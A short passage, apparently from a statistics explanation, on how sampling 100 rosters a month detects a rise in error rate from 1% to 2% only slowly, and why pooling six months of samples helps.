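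With only 100 rosters sampled each month, the company could take a long time to detect a modest change in the error rate. If the rate doubled from 1% to 2%, only about one monthly sample in seven would contain four or more errors, so the company should also add up the results over several months. After six months it would have sampled 600 rosters and would expect 6 errors at the old rate or 12 at the new one.
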